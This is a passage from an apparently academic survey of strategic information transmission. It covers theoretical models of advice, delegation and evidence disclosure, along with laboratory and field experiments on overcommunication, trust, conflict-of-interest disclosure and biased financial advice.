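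Their result may depend on the adviser having only one kind of evidence to look for. Ilinov and colleagues suggest that a dissenting adviser who could choose what to investigate might acquire different information rather than more. When they let the adviser choose freely, they find, as Dur and Swank do in their main model, that the principal should pick someone who leans the same way as the principal but is less certain.

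An expert who chooses what to learn may also have no reason to hide anything. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015), the expert decides, at a cost, how finely to distinguish between states, and the principal can't see her choice. In every equilibrium the expert reports everything she knows, because she wouldn't pay to learn a distinction that she didn't mean to report. Che and Kartik's adviser can't avoid inconvenient discoveries in this way. The principal in Pei's model may still learn little, since the expert may have chosen not to find out much.

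### Banning the easy answer

Even an expert who shares all the principal's goals may do too little research, because she does all the work and gets only part of the benefit. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) shows that a principal can get her to do more research by forbidding compromises.

Szalay's introductory example has three states, low, middle and high, with probabilities of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. Each state has its own best action. Each party loses 4 if the action is meant for a neighbouring state, and 16 if it confuses low with high. An expert who doesn't know the state chooses the middle action and expects to lose 3. Learning the state would avoid that loss, so she won't give up more than 3 to learn it.

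Now suppose the principal bans the middle action. An uninformed expert expects to lose

(3/8) × 16 + (1/4) × 4 = 7,

while an informed one loses 4 only in the middle state, or 1 on average. Learning the state is now worth 6. If it costs her between 3 and 6, the ban persuades her to investigate, and the principal's expected loss falls from 3 to 1. (Counting her costs as well, the two are better off together only if it costs less than 4.) Szalay compares this to a judge who must convict or acquit and can't settle on a verdict in between.

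Ordinary delegation bans extreme actions because a biased expert who knows the state would go too far. Szalay's expert is unbiased, and the principal instead bans moderate actions because they are the safest choice for an expert who hasn't learned the state. On the sliding scale, she chooses 0.5 if she knows nothing. Forbidding everything between 0.4 and 0.6 raises the loss by 0.01 if she is uninformed, but by only 0.0007 if she knows the state, because she then rarely wants a forbidden action.

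*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) studies an expert who is biased and must also put effort into getting information. For biases up to 0.25 on the sliding scale, the best delegation set has both a cap and a gap around the action the expert would choose if she learned nothing. With a larger bias, the principal may do better with a cap alone, set low enough to exclude that action.

Their most surprising result is that a slightly biased expert can be better than an unbiased one. Suppose an expert learns the state with probability

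1 − e^(−*x*/0.08),

where *x* is her gain from knowing it. An unbiased expert with complete freedom learns it 65 percent of the time, and the principal loses 0.0294 on average. A small gap barely improves on this.

Now suppose the expert has a bias of 0.036, and the principal forbids any choice between 0.416 and 0.656 and sets a cap of about 0.99. If the expert learns nothing, she prefers 0.536, which is midway between the edges of the gap, so she is willing to choose 0.416. That is only 0.084 from the 0.5 the principal would want, whereas a gap of the same width would move an unbiased expert 0.12 away from it. The principal therefore loses less by punishing ignorance. The biased expert learns the state 70 percent of the time, and the principal's expected loss falls to 0.0287.

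The gain is tiny, and in Ball and Gao's calculations for the sliding scale the best bias is never more than about 0.045. Their general condition assumes squared losses and a symmetric distribution of states. If *c*(*e*) is the cost of learning the state with probability *e*, and *e*₀ is the probability an unbiased expert with complete freedom would choose, some small bias is better than none whenever

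*c*′(*e*₀)/*c*″(*e*₀) > 1 − *e*₀.

The left side is large if effort responds strongly to incentives. The right side is the chance that the expert learns nothing, in which case the gap leads to a worse decision. So the expert must already be fairly well motivated, but still able to do more.

### Paying advocates

Sometimes the principal needs evidence on both sides of a question. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 why it may be better to hire two advocates than one impartial investigator. Their argument applies when the principal can reward people only according to the final decision.

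Suppose one search looks for evidence in favour of a change and another looks for evidence against it, which on its own would lead the principal to move the other way. Each search succeeds half the time. The principal keeps the status quo if both searches fail, or if both succeed, because the evidence then cancels out.

Suppose an investigator gets a bonus whenever the decision moves away from the status quo. The investigator earns it half the time whether they make one search or two, because a second success can cancel the first. No bonus, however large, will therefore motivate the second search. A bonus for keeping the status quo is no better, since the investigator could earn it by doing nothing.

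Two advocates don't have this problem. Each gets a bonus only if the decision goes their way, which happens a quarter of the time if both search and never for an advocate who doesn't search. A bonus of four times the cost of a search is therefore enough. Each advocate has a reason to hide evidence that helps the other side, but the other side is looking for it too. If the principal could pay for each piece of evidence separately, a single investigator could search for both sides.

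### Evidence that an expert can hide but not fake

Advocates' silence would do little harm if the principal always knew what to infer from it. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that an expert may be unable to gain from hiding evidence, however biased she is.

On the sliding scale with *b* = 0.1, suppose the expert can prove the exact state or say nothing, and the principal knows that she has the proof. If the principal answers silence with 0.5, the expert hides only states between 0.3 and 0.5. Below 0.3, even she thinks 0.5 is too high and prefers the action she would get by proving the state. The principal can work out that the hidden states average 0.4, so it should answer silence with 0.4 instead.

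The expert then hides states between 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.3, so the principal again lowers the action it takes when she is silent. This process, called unravelling, continues until the principal treats silence as proof that the state is 0 and she reveals every other state. The principal gets the first best without any commitment, whereas cheap talk with the same expert would leave it with a loss of 0.031. A larger bias doesn't help her, because the average of the states she hides is always below the action she gets by hiding them.

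Unravelling stops early if she may have no evidence. Suppose she learns and can prove the state with probability *p*, and otherwise knows nothing. Silence could now be innocent. For small biases, the principal answers it with

½ − 2*b*²*p*/(1 − *p*),

provided that this is at least 2*b*. With *b* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.75, the answer is 0.44, and the expert hides states between 0.24 and 0.44. The principal's expected loss is 0.024, compared with 0.021 from an honest expert who finds evidence equally often. Most of the loss comes from her ignorance, not her bias. This uncertainty about whether she has evidence is also what allows Che and Kartik's adviser to hide some of his.

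Honest experts can also stop the unravelling if they don't prove what they say. Suppose a tenth of experts simply state the truth, while the rest want the largest possible budget and prove the state only if it helps them. A principal who hears an unsupported claim can't assume the worst, because it may come from an honest expert. In equilibrium, self-interested experts prove any state above 0.25. Those with worse projects make unsupported claims above 0.25, spread so that every such claim gets a budget of exactly 0.25.

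The numbers balance because 7.5 percent of all experts are honest and have a state above 0.25, with an average of 0.625. Another 22.5 percent are pretenders, whose states average 0.125. Together they average

(0.075 × 0.625 + 0.225 × 0.125)/0.30 = 0.25.

An honest expert with an excellent project gets the same budget as experts who only pretend to have one. The principal could avoid this by requiring proof from everyone, if honest experts were willing to provide it.

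### When the goals are the same

An expert who knows the state and wants to share it still has to describe it. Sobel's survey uses binary digits to make this point. A number may take infinitely many digits to state exactly, and each one takes some effort to communicate. On the sliding scale, each digit cuts the range of possible states in half, so the principal's expected loss after *n* digits is

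1/(12 × 4ⁿ).

Each party's loss is 0.021 after one digit and 0.005 after two. Suppose the expert has no bias, but sending each digit lowers her payoff by 0.005. She sends two digits. A third would reduce each party's loss by only 0.0039, so she doesn't send it, even though the combined reduction of 0.0078 is more than 0.005. An expert who wants the same decision as the principal can therefore still leave out useful detail.

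With a bias of *b* = 0.1, an expert can credibly say only "low" or "high", which takes one binary digit, and the principal loses 0.031. Removing her bias lowers the loss by 0.010 if the principal still has time for only one digit. Allowing a second digit without removing her bias doesn't change the loss. Doing both lowers it by 0.026. Removing bias is therefore worth more when the parties can also communicate in detail.

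*Not so cheap talk* (Hertel and Smith, 2009) models an academic adviser and a student who have the same preferences, but more complex messages cost the adviser more. The more likely the student is to choose the wrong action by mistake, the less informative the adviser's message is. The paper also gives an example with differing preferences in which higher communication costs improve the advice.

The principal has to make an effort too. In *Modes of Communication* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2004), the chance that the principal understands the expert is *xy*, where *x* is the expert's effort in explaining and *y* is the principal's effort in listening. Suppose understanding adds 0.4 to each party's payoff, and making an effort of *e* subtracts *e*³/3. Each party then chooses an effort of 0.4, so the principal understands only 16 percent of the time. If they could agree on an effort of 0.8 each,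 the principal would understand 64 percent of the time, and both parties' payoffs would double.

They could also fail to communicate at all. If one party makes no effort, the other's effort is wasted, so there is always an equilibrium in which neither tries. A fixed cost can make this the only equilibrium. If each must first spend 0.05, perhaps to learn the other's technical vocabulary, both give up, because each gains only 0.043 when they choose their efforts separately. If they could agree to work harder, each would gain 0.085, enough to cover the fixed cost. Better incentives for honesty wouldn't help, because neither has any reason to lie.

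Closer alignment can even make the principal worse off. Dewatripont and Tirole distinguish between decisions that the principal can carry out only if it understands the expert, such as putting a mentor's lesson into practice, and decisions that it only has to approve. Suppose an expert wants approval for a project that will bring the principal either +1 or −1. The expert doesn't know which, but the principal can tell if it understands her explanation.

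If the chance of a good project is 45 percent, the principal rejects anything it doesn't understand, so the expert has to explain. If she succeeds half the time, the principal gets 0.225, before subtracting the effort of following her explanation. If the chance rises to 55 percent, the principal approves the project without understanding it. An explanation could then only change the decision to a rejection, so she stops explaining, and the principal's payoff falls to 0.10. The principal would do better to commit to rejecting whatever it doesn't understand, even though the project is now more likely to be good than bad.

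## What people do when they give and take advice

When people play Crawford and Sobel's game for money in a laboratory, experts reveal less as their bias grows, as the theory predicts. But experts reveal more than they would in any equilibrium, and principals trust them more than they should.

### Too honest and too trusting

John Dickhaut, Kevin McCabe and Arijit Mukherji ran the first direct test in 1995. Four experts advised four principals over twelve rounds about a state from 1 to 4. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) report in a survey of these experiments that the principals' actions matched the state better when the experts' bias was smaller. But at the larger biases, no equilibrium fitted what people did.

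*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) used a design that separates the equilibria more sharply. In the main sessions, 92 people, mostly UCLA undergraduates, played 20 to 31 rounds and never met the same partner twice. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the principal's action was a whole number from 1 to 9. Each player started with 110 points and lost more the further the action was from their ideal. The principal's ideal action equaled the state, and the expert's was higher by a fixed bias. At a bias of 4, babbling is the only equilibrium.

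| Bias | Correlation of message with state: predicted | Observed | Correlation of action with state: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

At the three larger biases, the messages were more informative than predicted, but the principals often misread them. With a bias of 4, for example, the state averaged only 3.25 when experts sent the message "5". Principals averaged 65.8 points at that bias, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by ignoring the advice and always choosing 5. The experts got 36.9 points, compared with 29.5 in equilibrium.

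Practice didn't help; Cai and Wang found no clear trend over 31 rounds. Giving the experts less accurate information made no noticeable difference either, so the principals weren't simply deferring to someone who knew the answer.

Trusting buyers can even keep a market going. Robert Forsythe, Russell Lundholm and Thomas Rietz let sellers make unverifiable claims about the quality of an asset. Theory predicts no trade in this setting, with or without talk. Blume, Lai and Lim explain that talk increased sales and so made the market more efficient, but mostly because buyers believed inflated claims, and they often paid more than the asset was worth.

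### Conscience or limited reasoning

One explanation is that people dislike lying. In a 2005 experiment, Uri Gneezy found that some people who would take money at another person's expense wouldn't do it if they had to lie. If an expert dislikes big lies more than small ones, she exaggerates only up to a point, and her messages stay informative.

The other explanation is that people think only a step or two ahead. In theory, the contest between exaggeration and discounting that Farrell and Rabin describe goes on until the words mean nothing, but they keep some meaning if some people stop early. Cai and Wang could classify about three quarters of their subjects by the step at which they stopped. At a bias of 4, an expert who expects the principal to subtract 4 adds 8, so she always says "9", which was by far the most common message.

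Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer tracked the eyes of experts in a similar game, but their results don't settle the matter. The experts looked too much at the payoffs for the true state and too little at the payoffs for other states, which suggests limited reasoning. Their pupils also dilated more when they told bigger lies, which could mean that they felt guilty or that lying takes more thought.

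Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, ran an experiment with 240 students in Hong Kong to separate the two explanations. The expert saw a colour, blue or green, and could say "blue", "green" or "either". The principal then chose the action for blue, the action for green or a safe action. The action that matched the colour paid the principal 80, the one that didn't match paid 10, and the safe one paid 50. The expert wanted the principal to choose the matching action when the colour was blue and the safe one when it was green. In equilibrium the principal always plays safe.

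One hundred and sixty of the students played in teams of two. Before choosing, each wrote to their partner about what they expected the other side to do and what their own team should do. The computer then picked one partner's choice at random and carried it out, so both partners had a reason to explain their thinking properly. Each student also reported the lower of two dice rolls and was paid more for reporting a higher number.

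In the teams, principals averaged 57.6 points instead of the predicted 50, so the experts had again revealed too much. But most experts did what was best for them given what they expected. When the colour was green, 53 percent said "either", which was literally true but also self-serving, because about half the principals responded by playing safe. A principal who knew that 92 percent of "either" messages came from experts who had seen green could have expected about 74 points from the action that was right for green.

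Experts' honesty about the dice poorly predicted their honesty towards the other team. They behaved the same whether or not they knew that the round would count towards the principal's pay, so concern for that pay can't explain much. Lafky and colleagues conclude that strategic thinking is the main cause. The evidence persuades me that a general dislike of lying isn't the main cause, but I'm less persuaded about a dislike of misleading a particular person, since lying about the dice didn't mislead anyone in particular.

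Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, also found that Taiwanese subjects communicated more than equilibrium predicts, but play came closer to equilibrium when the game had three possible states instead of five. This suggests that limited reasoning is part of the explanation, since a simpler game makes it easier to think ahead and there is no obvious reason it would make people less honest. Daniel Wood (2016) estimated the effects of limited reasoning and honesty together and found that both mattered, but limited reasoning mattered more.

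Limited reasoning, if that is the cause, doesn't always fade with experience. Andreas Blume, Douglas DeJong, Yong-Gwan Kim and Geoffrey Sprinkle had people play one game for 40 rounds. In the last five rounds, experts in one state were still getting their favourite action every time, although no equilibrium allows it. Experts in a second state could have gained by imitating them, but often asked for the action they wanted, which revealed their state. By then almost all the experts were pursuing their own interests, so conscience was probably not what kept the advice informative.

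### Keeping control

Dessein's result implies that, on the sliding scale, a principal should either let the expert decide or ignore her. Cai and Wang didn't test delegation, but their payoffs allow a comparison if we assume that an expert with authority would always take her favourite action.

| Bias | Principal's payoff from talk: predicted | Observed | From full delegation | From deciding alone |
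|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 95.4 | 93.5 | 102.0 | 71.6 |
| 2 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 71.6 |
| 4 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 62.9 | 71.6 |

At each of these biases, listening and then deciding was worse than one of the alternatives. The experts' extra honesty didn't change this, because the principals used it poorly.

In 2012, Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim used two games to test whether people delegate decisions when they should. In one, delegation was worse for the principal than deciding with honest advice or with no advice, and principals almost always kept their authority. In the other, delegation was better than relying on the uninformative advice the theory predicts. Most principals delegated, but a sizeable minority did not, and their experts still gave them some information. In 2013, Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening found a stronger attachment to control. Their subjects often kept authority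 even when they would have earned more by giving it up.

Unexpected honesty can also make central control work better than the theory implies. In Jordi Brandts and David Cooper's (2021) study of firms whose divisions need to coordinate, the divisions reported truthfully enough for a central manager to coordinate them efficiently.

All these experiments compare simple arrangements. They don't show whether principals would find the best cap on their own, or would resist lowering an action after an expert's choice revealed the state.

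### Two experts in the laboratory

In Battaglini's method for a two-dimensional decision, the decision maker asks each expert about the combination of facts on which she has no reason to lie. Emanuel Vespa and Alistair Wilson tested it with subjects who reported positions on two circles. According to Blume, Lai and Lim, the method worked reasonably well when each expert only had to be honest about one circle. When the right questions combined the two circles, the experts no longer revealed everything and exaggerated in the direction they favoured. An agency could therefore probably ask one reviewer about one project and a second reviewer about another, but reviewers might not respond as predicted if it asked them for the merit of one project plus three times the merit of the other.

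Competing experts may not stay informative when the question has a single dimension and their biases are hidden. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two experts each reported a number between −150 and 150 about a state between −100 and 100, and nobody else knew which way either was biased. Principals did well by averaging the two reports, but the experts exaggerated more as the rounds went on, and communication broke down.

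### Trust over many rounds

In Sobel's model of friends and enemies, a clean record is least reassuring just before an important decision. A 2021 experiment by David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel tested whether people understand this. It had 20 rounds, and the fifth mattered much more than the rest. About a quarter of the time, hostile experts told the truth until the fifth round and then lied. This earned more than the other tactics people used, because most principals weren't cautious in the fifth round if they hadn't yet caught the expert lying.

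People can also be too suspicious. In *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026), 262 participants from Waseda University's subject pool played a game in which an adviser has to seem both competent and impartial. A hidden pot is either blue or red and stays that colour for the whole game. Three of its five balls match its colour. In each period, the adviser draws three balls, one at a time with replacement, and recommends a colour. The guesser then names a colour. An unbiased adviser wants the guess to be right, while a biased adviser wants the guesser to name the same colour every time.

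A guesser with no other information should always follow the advice, because even advice from a probably biased adviser is better than none. When the adviser was human and might be biased, guessers followed the advice only about 75 percent of the time. If the adviser changed the recommended colour, the odds that the guesser followed the advice fell by more than half, and each further repetition of the same colour cut them by about a fifth. When guessers knew that the adviser was unbiased, repetition no longer made them less likely to follow the advice, but changes still did. This fits the explanation that guessers take repetition as a sign of bias and changes as a sign of ignorance.

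The distrust of revisions may have been partly reasonable. Unbiased human advisers changed their recommendations 3.7 times in the first ten periods, compared with 2.6 times for an advisory program that used all the evidence. Almost 90 percent of the human advisers' recommendations matched the majority colour of the latest three balls. A recommendation made this way is right about 65 percent of the time, so if an unbiased adviser recommends red, then red again, then blue, red is still the better guess. Kamijo and colleagues point out that the advisers' method can't justify penalising repetition, since repeated advice from such an adviser is good evidence.

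Guessers followed the program about six percentage points more often than they followed people. But when it might be biased, they still penalised it for changing its recommendation. The comparison with people is less clear because games with the program lasted 20 periods, while those with possibly biased humans lasted ten. Letting guessers draw a ball of their own helped them reject wrong advice and didn't reduce the share of correct guesses.

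Experts can have a reason to be honest even when nobody remembers their past advice. In *Project selection with biased advice* (Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman, 2025), advisers competed to get their own projects funded. Each adviser privately learned whether their project was worth $10 or a lower amount. The principal could fund one project, which ended the game, or reject them all and wait for new ones. An adviser earned the value of their project if it was funded and nothing otherwise.

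Suppose there are two advisers, 90 percent of projects are weak, and a weak one is worth $2. If the other adviser is honest, an adviser who lies about a weak project wins 95 percent of the time, for an expected $1.90. An adviser who tells the truth has a 90 percent chance of reaching another round, in which each adviser can expect $5, so honesty is worth an expected $4.50. The table shows how these amounts change in the other versions, along with the share of advisers with weak projects who admitted it. The shares follow from the paper's regressions.

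| Version | Value of honesty | Value of lying | Honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two advisers, 90% of projects weak, worth $2 | $4.50 | $1.90 | 85% |
| 75% of projects weak | $3.75 | $1.75 | 51% |
| 60% of projects weak | $3.00 | $1.60 | 65% |
| Weak projects worth $3.50 | $4.50 | $3.33 | 74% |
| Weak projects worth $5 | $4.50 | $4.75 | 51% |
| Three advisers | $2.70 | $1.81 | 72% |

The 277 participants responded to the incentives, but imprecisely. Half of the advisers were honest when lying paid slightly better, and many lied even when honesty paid about twice as much. In a second experiment, 219 people played ten times with changing partners. Advisers were again less honest when there were three of them than when there were two, and they became less honest over time. Beliefs may explain some of this, because an honest adviser does worse if the others lie, and the most pessimistic advisers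 responded most strongly to the incentives.

The incentive here resembles the one a quota creates. Participants changed partners, so they couldn't build reputations, and the experiment can't show which of the two motives is stronger.

### Disclosing conflicts of interest

Most of the models assume that the principal knows the expert's bias, so telling people about a conflict of interest ought to help them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found in 2005 that disclosure could hurt them instead. Their subjects estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jars closely, gave each subject a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the subject's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

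Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with an incentive to get high estimates suggested about $20 if the incentive was secret and $24 if the estimators knew about it. Disclosure made the estimators discount the advice more, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The estimates became less accurate, and the advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the exaggeration. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may inflate the figure to make up for it, and disclosure may make exaggeration feel more acceptable because the listener has been warned. The estimators found it hard to disregard a number once they had heard it. The experiment shows the combined effect but can't measure each cause separately.

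Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more obliged to follow it, partly because refusing would suggest that they thought the adviser was corrupt. People felt less pressure when someone else disclosed the conflict, when they could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later.

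Disclosure doesn't always do harm. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found in 2013 that it neither hurt nor helped in their experiment. A year later, Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. So disclosure seems more useful for changing which incentives advisers accept than for helping listeners correct for bias.

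### Do biased experts believe what they say?

In a laboratory, researchers can assign an adviser a bias and record the truth. In other settings they usually see only the advice and what happened next, so it is hard to tell a lie from a sincere mistake.

Stock analysts advise both sophisticated and naive investors. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, shows how this can change what an expert says. Suppose that on the sliding scale with *b* = 0.1, half of the clients follow the adviser's recommendation and the others correct for her bias. She then recommends θ + 0.2. More exaggeration would push the naive clients further than she wants, while less would leave the sophisticated ones further below what she wants.

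In general she adds *b*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of sophisticated clients. Sophisticated clients subtract the exaggeration and lose nothing. When *p* is one half, each naive client loses 0.04 and the average loss is 0.02. This is less than the 0.031 each client would lose if everyone were sophisticated, because the presence of naive clients makes her advice precise.

In 2007, Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar reported a similar division among American investors. Analysts seldom say "sell", so a sensible reader should take "hold" as bad news. Large traders tended to sell after a "hold" and did little after an ordinary "buy". Small traders took both at face value, even when the analyst's firm had business ties to the company. The study separated investors by the size of their trades, so it can't show whether a small trader was naive or just didn't think it worth checking.

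In 2014 the same two researchers looked at whether the analysts believed their own recommendations. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic should also make optimistic earnings forecasts. Many instead combined very favourable recommendations with less optimistic forecasts, particularly when they had stronger conflicts of interest. Their recommendations therefore seem to have been more strategic than sincere.

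The evidence on financial advisers is more mixed. Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent trained auditors, posing as clients with different portfolios, to advisers in the Boston area. The advisers often encouraged clients to chase recent returns, and pushed expensive, actively managed funds even on clients who already had cheap, diversified portfolios. The audit shows that the advice suited the advisers' interests, but it can't show that they knew it was bad.

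Some advisers probably believe in the poor advice they give. In 2021, Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero reported that Canadian advisers chased returns and bought expensive funds in their own accounts as well as their clients', and continued to do so after leaving the industry. Better disclosure or a smaller commission wouldn't correct such beliefs.

Commissions clearly matter elsewhere. Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar (2017) sent auditors to life insurance agents in India, who mostly recommended products that paid them well and suited the customer badly. When a new rule required agents to disclose their commission on one product, they switched to recommending other high-commission products that the rule didn't cover. A sincere belief in the first product wouldn't explain the switch.

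Li's study of NIH reviewers leaves the same question open, because it can't distinguish deliberate exaggeration from a reviewer's sincere belief that her own area matters more. Some of the apparent bias could also be good judgement, if publications and citations undervalue some kinds of work. Whether a reviewer believes what she says affects which remedy an agency should try. The fear of losing influence might stop her from overstating what she believes, but it wouldn't correct a mistaken belief. In either case, a separate quota for each field would limit how much money her field could gain.
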